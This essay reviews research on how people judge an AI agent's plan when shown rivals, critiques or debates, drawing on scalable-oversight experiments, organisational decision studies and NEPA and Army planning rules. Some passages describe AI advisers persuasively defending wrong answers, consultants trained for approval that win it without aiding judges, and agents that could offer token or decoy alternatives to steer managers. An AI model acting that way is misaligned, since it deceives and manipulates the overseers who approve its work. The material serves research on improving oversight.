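In the path maps study, people spent about 138 seconds longer when they saw several analyses. They also found the task more complex and the display harder to follow, and they may have put slightly more effort into understanding the material. The extra time is negligible for a hospital that moves its database once, but it adds up to nearly two hours a day for a developer who approves 50 small plans daily.

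Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found signs that going from three analyses to nine helped less than going from one to several, and that people may have engaged less deeply with nine. They connect this to choice overload, the idea that too many options tire people and leave them less satisfied. The differences between three and nine were too uncertain to show which number is best. Even so, three is a more sensible starting point than nine, and a second plan usually adds more than a third.

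Reviewers can sometimes get part of the benefit of seeing several proposals from just one. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested prompts for people reviewing an AI's plan for a piece of writing. Asking people to examine the plan's assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't increase their mental load. Asking them to simulate alternative scenarios took more effort and seemed less suited to reviewing a plan. For routine work, a list of the plan's assumptions may therefore be a better use of reviewers' time than a second plan.

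### What makes a rival useful

Some agents already generate alternative proposals but don't show them to users. *Agent-SAMA* (2025) describes a mobile phone agent that drafts five plans. An AI judge then scores them and picks one to carry out. Showing the user the runner-up would only add reading time. But all five drafts come from the same process, so the runner-up may depend on the same false assumption as the winner.

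A better alternative comes from a source that hasn't seen the first plan. The hospital could give the original problem to a model from another developer, a supplier that has moved similar databases, or its own technical staff. A second agent asked to improve the weekend move will probably propose another weekend move.

In software projects, human reviewers can supply an independent view because they know the project well enough to recognise alternatives that an AI agent hasn't offered. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that projects accepted 83.8 per cent of code changes proposed by AI agents and 91.0 per cent of those proposed by people. Projects rejected the agents' changes more often for reasons to do with the project, such as another solution being available or the change being too large, than for faults in the code.

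The rival proposal should also differ in a way that could change the decision. The manager can ask what would make the weekend move fail, then check whether the rival would fail for the same reason. If old records don't fit the new database, a plan that starts on Saturday instead of Friday will fail too, while a staged move would reveal the problem after only one clinic had moved.

Sometimes the most useful alternative doesn't meet the original request. *How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) shows people pairs of travel plans, where one plan meets the traveller's stated requirements and the other breaks one of them in exchange for something the traveller may value more. If the manager had asked for a move that finishes in one weekend, an agent that kept to that limit would never suggest the staged move. A good alternative could exceed the limit, as long as the manager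 is told that it does.

Finally, the manager needs to be able to reject every plan, although an experiment on prediction sets seems to suggest the opposite. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets* (2023), Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez had people label images with the help of an AI's list of possible labels. People who had to choose from the list did better than people who could also choose a label outside it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) explains that people who could go outside the list did so when it contained the right label more often than they found the right label when the list lacked it.

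That restriction works because the list nearly always contains the right answer and mistakes in either direction do equal harm. Neither is true of hospital plans. A failed move can do far more harm than the delay from rejecting a good plan, so letting managers reject every plan can be worthwhile even if they turn down more good plans than bad ones.

The approval screen should therefore describe keeping the old database in as much detail as the plans, including its cost and chance of failure. Otherwise, keeping the database will be the only option that nobody has argued for.

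## Does a critique or an opposing case help?

The hospital could also leave the weekend move as the only plan on the screen and have somebody argue against it. In a critique, that person points out the proposal's faults, such as old records that won't fit the new database, and doesn't have to suggest an alternative. In an opposing case, they argue for a different answer. Either way, the manager no longer has to find every objection alone.

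Researchers have studied critiques and opposing cases mainly as ways for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. They usually compare both with consultancy, in which one adviser argues for one answer and a judge decides. Consultancy is the closest laboratory model of an AI proposal shown without alternatives.

### One adviser, one case

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues introduced consultancy as an experimental baseline. In consultancy, a judge must choose between two possible answers to a question. A better-informed consultant argues for one of them, and the judge can question the consultant before deciding. In debate, two advisers argue for opposite answers and can attack each other's arguments.

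The hospital manager is in much the same position as the judge in a consultancy. The agent knows more about databases and argues for its plan, and nobody argues against it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) also treats a person's exchange with a single AI as structured like a consultancy.

Michael and colleagues were thinking about how AI models are trained. If raters can't tell a true answer from a false but convincing one, a model trained on their ratings may learn to be convincing rather than correct. To represent the worst case, the researchers made the consultant defend the wrong answer half the time.

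The questions were about science fiction stories that the advisers had read and the judges had not. Advisers could support their claims with short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the human advisers were students from New York University's debating team. Judges estimated how likely each answer was to be correct and could end the session whenever they liked, though each extra round slightly lowered their score.

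### How much does hearing the other side help people?

Three later studies also used human judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) kept the stories but used AI advisers throughout. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) asked 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technological developments.

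| Subject and advisers | Right after hearing one adviser | Right after a debate |
|---|---|---|
| Stories, human advisers | 74% | 84% |
| Stories, GPT-4 | 80% | 78% |
| Stories, GPT-4-Turbo | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, GPT-4o | 60% | 70% |
| New technologies, Claude Opus 4.5 | 49% | 58% |

In four of the five comparisons, people did about ten percentage points better after a debate. The strength of the evidence varies. Michael and colleagues added consultancy partway through their project, so the two groups differed in who took part and when. Carro and colleagues spread their participants over five experiments, and the gap in the last row could be due to chance. They found that debate improved on people's initial answers, which were right 41 per cent of the time, while consultancy made no real difference. But even after a debate, people were right only slightly more than half the time.

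GPT-4 is the exception in the table because it was bad at defending false answers. Judges were right 87 per cent of the time when it argued for the wrong answer and 74 per cent when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled judges 40 per cent of the time. Khan and colleagues made their AI advisers more persuasive by having one model write 16 versions of each argument and another pick the most convincing. In tests with AI judges, more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made it more accurate. A newer agent may therefore be riskier for a manager who reviews proposals without alternatives, if it writes better arguments for its bad plans as well as its good ones.

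Khan and colleagues also read the transcript of every wrong judgement. Their judges erred in 22 per cent of consultancies and 12 per cent of debates. In 74 per cent of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. In only 14 per cent, the judge agreed with the consultant despite having no plausible evidence. Most of the judges who erred had therefore seen real quotations that seemed to support the wrong answer, but not the ones that would have disproved it.

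Questions did not reliably bring out the missing evidence, because a judge who asks for contrary evidence and gets none can't tell whether none exists or the consultant is hiding it. Similarly, if the hospital manager asks the agent whether old records could cause trouble and the agent says it found no problems, the manager doesn't know how hard it looked.

Consultancy also left judges overconfident. Michael and colleagues' scoring rule penalised extra rounds and confidence in a wrong answer. A judge who called both answers equally likely and stopped at once would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in debates between people and −1.24 with a human consultant, so the average judge would have scored better by ignoring the consultant.

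Opposing cases can also fail to help. Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer questions about the same kind of stories. In Khan and colleagues' debates, the most common cause of error was that the adviser with the right answer chose poor quotations, which happened in 67 per cent of wrong judgements. If a critic overlooks the best objection to the weekend move, the manager may think the plan has been seriously tested.

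### What happens when the adviser is wrong

Rahman and colleagues recorded people's opinions before and after they talked to the adviser, so their figures show whom a consultant persuaded:

| Person's first answer | Answer the consultant defended | Sessions | Person right afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 135 | 90% |
| Right | Wrong | 140 | 49% |
| Wrong | Right | 83 | 75% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 90 | 19% |

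About half of the people who started with the right answer gave it up when the consultant argued for the wrong one. Those with mainstream views about COVID-19 did worst, with only 40 per cent keeping the right answer. Across all sessions with this group, 9 per cent went from right to wrong in debates, compared with 23 per cent in consultancies. Among sceptics, the advantage of debate was smaller and could be due to chance.

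The hospital manager, who has no first answer to defend, may be easier to persuade than these people were.

### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

In assigned consultancy, a single adviser has to defend the wrong answer half the time. A hospital's agent would not be told to do that, and a good one would be much more reliable than such an adviser, so this comparison makes debate look better than it should. Open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses the answer to defend, is a fairer baseline.

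In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) compared this with an open version of debate, in which one adviser argues for the answer it chose and an opponent argues against it. The judges were AI models, most of them weaker than the advisers. The consultant chose the right answer on 71 to 88 per cent of questions, depending on the type of task.

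In open consultancy, the judges were about as easily convinced when the consultant was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, where an opponent argued against the answer, they rejected far more of the wrong answers but also accepted slightly fewer of the right ones. Debate was not clearly more accurate overall. Judges were more accurate with open consultancy on questions about a text they couldn't see, and on other tasks the strongest judge did about equally well with both.

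For this comparison, Kenton and colleagues reused the assigned sessions in which the consultant happened to defend the answer the model would have chosen, so the consultants were still following instructions. Nobody in these studies has run the same comparison with human judges, but Rahman and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. People agreed with the consultant in 84 per cent of the sessions where it was right and 63 per cent of those where it was wrong. After debates, they chose the wrong answer 30 per cent of the time.

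Suppose an adviser is right about 900 of 1,000 claims and people respond as they did in the experiment:

| | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 63 | 30 |
| Right answers rejected | 145 | 269 |
| Total errors | 208 | 299 |

Debate halves the number of wrong answers that people accept, but it also leads them to reject many more right answers, so they make more errors in total. By this estimate, people are more accurate overall with a single adviser if it is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. This may help explain why Recchia and colleagues, whose AI was right 75 per cent of the time, found no reliable gain in accuracy from a short debate.

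The estimate probably makes the single adviser look better than it is. An AI's honest mistakes tend to fall on hard questions, where people are less likely to notice them. People who know that an adviser is usually right would also follow it more often. And some errors matter more to a hospital than others. With the figures in the table, debate is the better procedure if accepting a wrong answer does more than about four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true of a move that might lose patients' appointments, but not of a routine edit to a file.

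### Where does the gain come from?

In a debate, unlike a consultancy, the judge sees evidence for both answers, can compare the two cases directly, and reads each side's reply to the other. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) added these differences one at a time to separate their effects. The judge was an AI model trained on people's verdicts in earlier experiments, and it answered 433 questions about stories it couldn't read.

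| What the judge read | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One side's case | 68% |
| Each side's case in a separate session, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% |
| Both cases together, neither replying to the other | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Averaging the verdicts helps even though the judge never sees the two cases together. Suppose the judge gives the right answer an 80 per cent chance after reading only the case for it, and gives the wrong answer a 65 per cent chance after reading only the case for that one. The second verdict is wrong and leaves the right answer 35 per cent, but averaging the two gives the right answer (80 + 35) ÷ 2, or 57.5 per cent. If the judge believes each case a bit too readily, the error cancels out, just as the shared inflation b did when the manager compared two plans.

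Reading both cases together added another three points. Letting the advisers reply to each other added at most two, and those two may instead come from training, since the debaters had trained to beat an opponent and the consultants only to convince the judge. Judges were as accurate with one-turn debates, which left no room for replies, as with two-turn debates. At least seven of the nine points therefore came from seeing the other side's case.

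For a hospital, this suggests that a single statement of the case against the weekend move could provide most of the benefit, without the manager having to follow a long exchange between two agents. Khan and colleagues likewise found that human judges were no more accurate when they could question the debaters than when they read a finished debate.

Rebuttal may still matter while a model is learning. After training, the debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the stories, and the judge became 4 percentage points more accurate. The consultants came to rely on repetition, and nearly everything they quoted in their second speech had already appeared in their first. Their success rate in winning approval rose from 36 per cent to about half, but the judge became no more accurate. An agent that trains only on whether users approve its lone plans could likewise get better at winning approval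 without helping users judge those plans more accurately.

### A critique when no rival is on the table

In all the experiments so far, the judge knew both possible answers from the start. Even a judge who heard only one consultant could ask why the other answer was wrong. The manager who sees only the weekend move doesn't know that a staged move is possible, so a lone proposal leaves out more than consultancy does. An opposing case might help the manager more than it helped these judges, because it would also reveal the staged move.

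The two-answer format also makes the critic's job easier. One of the answers has to be right, so any good argument against one supports the other. By contrast, a serious fault in the hospital's weekend move is no evidence that a staged move would work, because keeping the old database might be best.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied tasks closer to reviewing a plan. One AI model, the proposer, wrote a computer program or solved a visual puzzle. A second model, the critic, said whether it agreed with the solution and why, but did not offer its own. A weaker AI model, which could read the whole problem and the whole solution, then judged whether the solution was right.

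The researchers scored the judges with a measure called macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right solutions and recognising wrong ones. A perfect judge scores 1. These are the results for 976 programming problems with one pair of proposer and critic, first with a smaller judge and then with one the same size as the debaters:

| What the judge saw | Smaller judge | Larger judge |
|---|---|---|
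| The solution | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The solution and the proposer's defence of it | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The solution and one critique | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| A full debate | 0.833 | 0.837 |

A single critique helped as much as a full debate in three pairings of debater and judge, one working on programming and two on visual puzzles. In all three, debate raised the score by 14 to 16 points out of 100 compared with open consultancy. For the programming pair, the gain fell to 7 points when the researchers simplified the judge's instructions, and it nearly vanished with a stronger judge, as the table shows.

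The judges improved mainly by accepting fewer wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they endorsed fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones they rejected hardly changed. This is a better result than the estimate from the COVID-19 debates, where caution also led people to reject many right answers. One likely reason is that the critic was free to agree with a right solution, whereas in a debate with assigned sides somebody always argues against the right answer.

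In the other two pairings, the critique did nothing. Elasky and colleagues found that a critique helped only under two conditions:

- **The critic has to be better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones.** Otherwise the judge has nothing to gain by listening. In the two pairings that failed, the critic was no better at this than the judge was when it saw only the solution.
- **The judge has to check what the critic claims.** When a critic pointed to an input that would make a program fail, successful judges worked through that input for themselves. In the pairings that failed, judges tended to summarise who had said what. One of these judges checked the solution for itself in 67 to 82 per cent of reviewed cases without a critic and in only 16 to 31 per cent with one.

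Both conditions held in the three pairings that succeeded, and neither held in the two that failed, so the experiment can't show which matters more. Five pairings are also too few to establish a rule. But it makes sense that both conditions would matter for people. A good AI critic will probably know more than the hospital manager about how database moves fail. It is less certain that the manager will check its claims, given how readily doctors accepted wrong advice that came with citations. A critique such as "records from before 2009 have no postcode, and the new database requires one" at least gives the manager something to look up.

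Elasky and colleagues also tested whether the critic helped simply because a second model had worked on the problem. They replaced the critic with a second consultant, which wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the first. On the programming pairing in the table, the judge's results with two consultants and with one differed by no more than chance could explain. On a weaker pairing, the judge did worse with two consultants, but a critic hadn't helped there either, so there was no benefit for the second consultant to match.

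This seems to contradict Arnesen and colleagues, who found that a second case helped a great deal. But their two consultants had to defend opposite answers, exactly one of which was right. Elasky and colleagues' consultants each defended their own solution, and both solutions could be right or both wrong. The judge had to decide whether each solution worked, and an argument for one did not test the other. Similarly, a manager who receives a weekend plan and a staged plan, each with an argument in its favor, learns little about whether the weekend plan will fail.

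Telling the judge to be suspicious did not work as well as giving it a critique. The researchers had originally instructed the judge to treat the proposer's defence as biased and to work through an example before deciding. When they removed these and similar instructions, the smaller judge's score in consultancy rose by 8 points. The warnings seem to have made it reject correct solutions. When the judge had a critique to read, the instructions made almost no difference.

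### How good are AI critics?

Elasky and colleagues cite experiments by Saunders and colleagues in 2022 and McAleese and colleagues in 2024, in which AI-written critiques helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code. Some of the critiques described problems that didn't exist. In the 2022 experiments, larger models wrote better critiques but also produced work that was harder to criticise, so critiques won't necessarily become more effective as models improve.

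More recent AI critics find many errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 of the errors and the worst found 30. Together the systems found 93, because they missed different errors. If a hospital can afford a second critic, it should probably choose a different model rather than run the same one again.

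All seven of the errors that no system found were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper. This is worrying for anyone reviewing a single plan. The weekend move might be dangerous because it includes no way back to the old database, and a critic that checks the plan line by line may never notice. A rival plan that includes a way back could make the omission easier to spot.

Litvak did not count false objections. They matter more when several critics work together, because the manager receives all of the critics' mistakes as well as their discoveries. Such mistakes can sound convincing. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026), a test of AI reviewers for scientific papers, gave the reviewers only the text of each paper, yet some reviews contained confident and specific criticisms of the figures.

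People catch only some of these mistakes. *EduPanel* (2026) describes a test in which experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, after errors had been planted in some of the assessments. The experts caught 44 per cent of the errors and wrongly objected to 10 per cent of the correct assessments. They often recognised that something was wrong but didn't change their own ratings.

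Suppose an AI critic raises 100 objections to the agent's plans over a year, and 30 are false. A manager who judged them as well as these experts did would dismiss about 13 of the false objections and 7 of the sound ones. The manager would then act on about 63 sound objections and 17 false ones, and each false one could delay the hospital or lead it to reject a good plan. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critics erred more often by approving wrong solutions than by inventing faults, so false reassurance may be the bigger danger in some kinds of work.

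Showing a critique only when the reviewer seems likely to need it could limit the drawbacks. Srinivasan and Thomason tried this with two groups of 30 people who answered questions with help from a small language model. In one group, the assistant argued against its own answer when a user's trust was high and for it when trust was low. On the questions where trust was very high or very low, this group was right 67.8 per cent of the time, compared with 58.4 per cent for the group that didn't see these arguments. Because the assistant argued both for and against its answers, we can't tell how much of the gain came from the critical arguments. A hospital using this method would also need to know how much its managers trusted the agent at a given moment.

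### Devil's advocates and real dissenters

Organisations assigned people to argue against proposals long before they had AI critics. Macmillan's teaching material distinguishes two methods. In devil's advocacy, someone tests an idea by raising counterarguments, whether or not they believe them. In dialectical inquiry, they also propose a different solution. A critique of the weekend move resembles devil's advocacy, or dialectical inquiry if it also proposes a staged move.

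A critique and an opposing case both seem to be better than a single recommendation. Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* reports that in earlier research, both methods improved groups' performance compared with approaches that relied on an expert and involved no conflict. That comparison resembles the one between debate and consultancy. According to De Dreu and Weingart (2003), a 1990 review by Schwenk found that individuals who heard a devil's advocate made better judgements than those who didn't.

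It is unclear which of the two works better. Schweiger and Finger (1984) called the earlier findings equivocal and found signs that the order of presentation could affect the results. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex planning task. Groups with a devil's advocate produced better assumptions, but they took longer to finish their plans than groups that used dialectical inquiry. Better assumptions would help a manager who mainly worries that the weekend move rests on a false one, but they would be less useful to a manager who has already decided to reject the move and needs an alternative.

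A devil's advocate may also be a poor imitation of someone who really disagrees. Spirituality & Health's *how to make the best decisions* (2018) describes an experiment in which people considered how much compensation to award in a legal case. Each participant favoured a low sum and read that two others agreed. Another person argued for a high sum. Some participants believed this was the person's real opinion, while others knew the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate. Both groups received the same arguments, which the researchers had written in advance.

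People who faced the devil's advocate mostly thought of more reasons for their original view. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), measured the number and quality of groups' solutions. Genuine dissent worked better than role-play, even when the group knew that the devil's advocate privately held the opinion they were arguing for. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth explains that people can't really argue with somebody who is pretending. A sincere dissenter can help even when wrong, because the challenge frees others to disagree with the majority.

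It isn't obvious how this applies to an AI critic, which may have no opinion to be sincere about. But an AI critic's objection is more informative if the critic was free to approve the plan. Suppose a fifth of an agent's plans are bad, and a critic that is free to approve objects to 80 per cent of the bad plans and 20 per cent of the good ones. Out of 100 plans, it objects to 16 bad ones and 16 good ones, so an objection raises the chance that a plan is bad from 20 to 50 per cent. A critic told to object every time will object to all 100, so the manager learns nothing from the fact that it objected and has to judge each argument on its merits, which people find hard.

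A manager who decides alone also differs from the groups in these experiments, where part of the benefit came from breaking up a majority. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) reports a test of an AI devil's advocate in group discussions that included junior members. The AI made one junior participant feel less isolated: "It wasn't just me who had a different opinion". But its effect on the groups' decisions was subtle, and another junior participant thought that if the outcome would be the same either way, the group might as well save its energy and decide without the AI.

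## What happens where rules already require alternatives?

Organisations had to decide whether to consider one proposal or several long before AI agents wrote plans. Some recorded how those decisions turned out, and some work under rules that require alternatives. None of this evidence involves an AI's plan, but it all comes from people with real money, projects or lives at stake.

### Decisions with one option and with several

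Paul Nutt, a management researcher at Ohio State University, spent two decades collecting decisions from American and Canadian organisations. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) analysed 356 of them, including staff cuts, new products and purchases of hospital scanners. For each decision, he separately interviewed the person responsible and another participant, and kept the case only if their accounts could be reconciled. He then checked whether the decision was still in use two years after the organisation put it into effect.

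Managers developed more than one option in less than a fifth of these decisions. The decisions with more than one option succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the others.

One failure began when another company offered an air-conditioning manufacturer a licence for a solar heat pump. In return, the manufacturer had to develop a key part, the heat wheel. It spent eight years looking for a suitable material and never found one. The chief executive never looked for a heat pump without a heat wheel, or for another way to save energy. Nutt reports that once the chief executive had accepted the idea, nobody was prepared to challenge it.

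*The Identification of Solution Ideas During Organizational Decision Making* (Nutt, 1993) examined 168 decisions. Chip and Dan Heath's popular book *Decisive* reports that the study's "whether or not" decisions, in which managers considered a single option, failed 52 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for decisions with two or more alternatives. In *Making great decisions* (2015), Chip Heath says that leadership teams consider exactly one alternative in 70 per cent of important strategic decisions.

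The larger study defines failure narrowly, by whether a decision was carried out and stayed in use. A merger succeeded if the companies completed it, and a new computer system failed if the organisation kept using the old one. A weekend move that lost hundreds of appointments would count as a success if the hospital was still using the new database two years later. Nutt found that decisions that stayed in use also tended to get higher ratings for value, so the measure is some indication of a decision's value, but it can't show whether managers approved plans they should have rejected.

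*Number of alternatives and efficiency in different types of top-management decisions* (Gemünden and Hauschildt, 1985) examined 83 decisions that the managers of a company with 1,380 employees made over 18 months, according to nishio's summary in *Quantity of choices and quality of decision making*. Eight years later, the same managers rated each decision as very good, satisfactory or poor. The odds of a "very good" rating were 16.7 times higher for decisions with three options than for those with two.

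The odds ratio of 16.7 exaggerates the difference in how often decisions were very good. If 5 per cent of the two-option decisions were very good, the odds were 1 to 19, and multiplying them by 16.7 gives a share of about 47 per cent, which is about nine times as high. Chip Heath reports a sixfold difference between one alternative and two in what appears to be the same study. The two accounts might agree if Gemünden and Hauschildt counted rejecting a lone proposal as an option, because a yes-or-no decision would then have two options.

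The managers were also rating their own decisions. *Ex-Post Rationalisation in Business Decision Making* (2017) reviews research suggesting that managers' satisfaction with a decision may be unrelated to how well it turned out. Comparing options could raise satisfaction even if it didn't improve the decision, much as tasting all the wines together made people more committed to their choice.

### Why these studies can't show cause

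None of these researchers assigned the number of options at random, so the managers who considered several may have differed in other ways. Such differences could produce the success rates Nutt found even if extra options had no effect. Suppose well-run decisions succeed 80 per cent of the time and badly run ones 50 per cent, however many options there are. If two-thirds of the decisions with several options were well run, but only a fifth of those with one, the success rates would be 70 and 56 per cent, which are the figures Nutt found.

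Good management could easily have produced an effect that large. When managers showed the people affected why a change was needed, and later that it had improved performance, 96 per cent of decisions were still in use after two years, compared with 53 per cent when managers only announced a decision. That gap is three times the gap between decisions with several options and decisions with only one.

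Managers may also collect more options when conditions are easier. In the 1993 study, repeated searches for ideas worked well when the decision was less important, less urgent and well supported by staff. A manager with three quiet months and a capable team can collect several plans for moving a database, but would probably have handled the move well with only one.

Difficulty can also distort the comparison the other way. If harder problems attract more options, a simple comparison will make having more options look less useful than it is. In the German study, the few decisions with four options turned out worse than those with three, but nishio notes that the four-option decisions all concerned highly complex problems. *How Decision Makers Evaluate Alternatives and the Influence of Complexity*, Nutt's study of 317 decisions, even uses the number of alternatives as one measure of a decision's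 complexity.

Some of the managers Nutt studied asked vendors or consultants for proposals, used them to learn what was available, and then asked again with better requirements. All nine decisions made this way lasted, compared with 63 per cent of the 34 that used a single search. If repeated searching made no difference, nine successes in a row would happen less than 2 per cent of the time. But nine cases is very few, and the managers chose their own method. Still, the procedure might help, and a hospital could copy it by using an agent's first plan to learn what to ask for in the second.

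If everyone had to consider alternatives, less careful managers would do it too. But managers who have already made up their minds may comply only on paper.

Even a simple approval rule can have the opposite of its intended effect. *Behavioral Strategy and the Strategic Decision Architecture of the Firm* describes a private equity firm whose 12-member committee rejected any investment that two members opposed. The firm thought it was still taking too much risk, so it let a single objection block a proposal. Members then became reluctant to object, because each would have to do so alone, and the committee accepted risky investments. The firm got better results when it required four objections, which encouraged members to form coalitions and argue.

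### A duty to study alternatives

The US National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to write a detailed statement before they take a major action that would significantly affect the environment. The statement originally had to cover "alternatives to the proposed action". In 2023, Congress amended the law to require "a reasonable range of alternatives" that are technically and economically feasible and meet the purpose and need of the proposal. The statement must now also cover the option of taking no action, including any environmental harm that would result.

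The act requires agencies to study alternatives but doesn't require them to choose the best one. The Supreme Court held in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) that the act prohibits uninformed decisions rather than unwise ones, so an agency can describe a less harmful road and still build the more harmful one.

Three changes in 2025 gave agencies more freedom or less time:

- The Council on Environmental Quality, a White House office, withdrew the regulations that had told all agencies how to carry out the act. The 1978 version had called the comparison of alternatives "the heart" of the statement. Agencies now rely on the statute and their own procedures.
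- In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a case about a railway in Utah, the Supreme Court told judges to defer substantially to agencies' choices, including those they make when assessing feasible alternatives.
- Congress let a project's sponsor pay 125 per cent of the expected cost of a review in exchange for a deadline of one year instead of two.

The statute still requires examining a reasonable range of feasible alternatives, but courts are now less likely to overturn a weak attempt to do so.

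### Alternatives written to lose

Court cases show several ways to satisfy the duty without offering a real choice. One is to define the goal so narrowly that only the favoured plan can meet it. In *Simmons v. US Army Corps of Engineers* (1997), the Corps accepted that the purpose of a proposed dam in Illinois was to supply water to a city and a neighbouring water district from a single source, so it never studied using separate sources. The appeals court rejected this and warned that an agency could "contrive a purpose so slender" that it ruled out competing alternatives.

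Another is to offer near copies. In *Muckleshoot Indian Tribe v. US Forest Service* (1999), the agency planned to exchange land with a timber company. Apart from the option of taking no action, it had studied only two alternatives in detail, and they were virtually identical. The court found this range of alternatives inadequate.

But even where the law requires alternatives, an agency can sometimes choose between a single proposal and doing nothing. In *Citizens Against Burlington v. Busey* (1991), the Federal Aviation Administration had examined only two options in detail, approving the expansion of Toledo's airport or taking no action. The court accepted this because the agency had defined its goal as helping the city launch a new cargo hub.

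These cases show that token alternatives exist, but not how common they are, because opponents challenge only some statements in court and have more reason to challenge weak ones. Counting how often agencies switch to a different plan wouldn't show this either. An agency that always picks its original proposal may be writing token alternatives, or it may have identified the best plan before the formal study began.

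The same methods would work in a hospital. The agent could rule out the staged move by defining its task as "move every record in one weekend". If it has to supply three plans, it could add a weekend move that starts on Saturday and another that costs more. Besides wasting the manager's time, these additions may make the agent's favoured plan more popular, because an inferior near copy can act as a decoy.

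The proposer also usually writes the description of the fallback. In the agenda-setter model, a proposer can win approval for more when the reviewer thinks the fallback is bad. The 2023 amendment requires agencies to report the environmental harm of doing nothing. That information is useful, but the requirement also gives an agency a chance to make inaction look worse.

### What the environmental duty costs

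The Council on Environmental Quality found that 1,276 environmental impact statements completed between 2010 and 2018 took an average of 4.5 years, with a median of 3.5 years. In 2023 Congress limited full statements to two years, though agencies can extend the deadline, and normally to 150 pages.

Besides the time spent studying alternatives, these figures include fieldwork, public comments, disputes between agencies, and periods when a sponsor stops work or changes the project. An agency that studied only its preferred plan would still face much of this.

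The council has estimated that less than 1 per cent of federal reviews require a full statement and about 95 per cent use a categorical exclusion, a finding that this type of action normally has no significant effect. The most demanding duty to study alternatives therefore applies to a small minority of decisions, chosen by their likely consequences. A hospital could likewise require rival plans for its appointment database but not for a change to the font on its website.

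### Courses of action in military planning

Army staffs work to deadlines of hours or days, so they need a faster procedure. The US Army's manual on planning, FM 5-0, calls its version the military decision-making process. After a staff has analysed its mission, it does the following:

1. It develops several courses of action, which are broad plans for carrying out the mission.
2. It tests each one in a war game, where staff members act out the plan, the enemy's likely response and their own reply.
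3. It compares the plans on criteria chosen beforehand, such as speed or risk.
4. It recommends one to the commander, who can choose it, choose another, change one or reject them all.

Under the manual, staff are supposed to judge each plan by itself in the war game and compare the plans only afterwards. The procedure therefore uses separate evaluation to find faults in a plan and joint evaluation to choose between plans. A hospital could do the same by asking how the weekend move might fail before it looks at the staged one.

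The manual also addresses token plans. It requires every course of action to be feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and "distinguishable", which means significantly different from the others. So two attacks along the same road with slightly different timetables shouldn't count as two plans.

| | US environmental law | US Army planning |
|---|---|---|
| Who writes the alternatives | The agency, often with the project's sponsor | The commander's staff |
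| Test of a real alternative | Feasible, and meets the purpose and need | Feasible, acceptable, suitable, complete and distinguishable |
| Is doing nothing an option? | Yes, and the agency has to study it | Usually not, because the staff has been given a mission |
| Who can object | The public, other agencies and courts | The staff and the commander |
| When time is short | Statutory deadlines, with possible extensions | The commander can order a single course of action |

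Staffs still produce plans that nobody expects to be chosen, which officers call "throwaway" courses of action. A staff that knows which plan its commander prefers can develop it carefully and add two weak ones to make up the required number. This happens outside armies too. Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, joked in *White House Years* that officials would offer a choice of "nuclear war, present policy, or surrender". The officers' term and Kissinger's joke are good evidence that experienced people recognise the practice, but they don't show how often it happens.

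Plans that nobody would choose can still pass a test that requires the options to differ. Surrender, for example, is clearly different from present policy. The tests of feasibility and acceptability are meant to exclude such plans, but the staff that wrote the plans is usually the first to apply these tests. A commander might learn more by asking each staff member which plan they would choose. If they all name the same one, either it is much better than the others or the others were never serious.

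### When a commander asks for only one plan

Under the manual, a commander who is short of time can limit the number of courses of action or direct the staff to develop just one. Army planners also follow a rule of thumb that a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time, so that subordinate units have the rest to prepare. With 24 hours before an operation, the headquarters would have eight. If each war game took two hours, testing three plans would leave two hours for everything else, while testing one would leave six.

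Some researchers think that in many cases planners should normally develop a single plan. The psychologist Gary Klein studied experienced commanders, first in fire services and then in armies, and found that they rarely compared options. They recognised a situation as familiar, thought of a response that would probably work, and imagined carrying it out. If they saw a problem, they changed the plan or moved to another. With the retired US Marine officer John Schmitt, Klein turned this into a planning method in which the commander identifies one promising course of action early and the staff looks for its faults.

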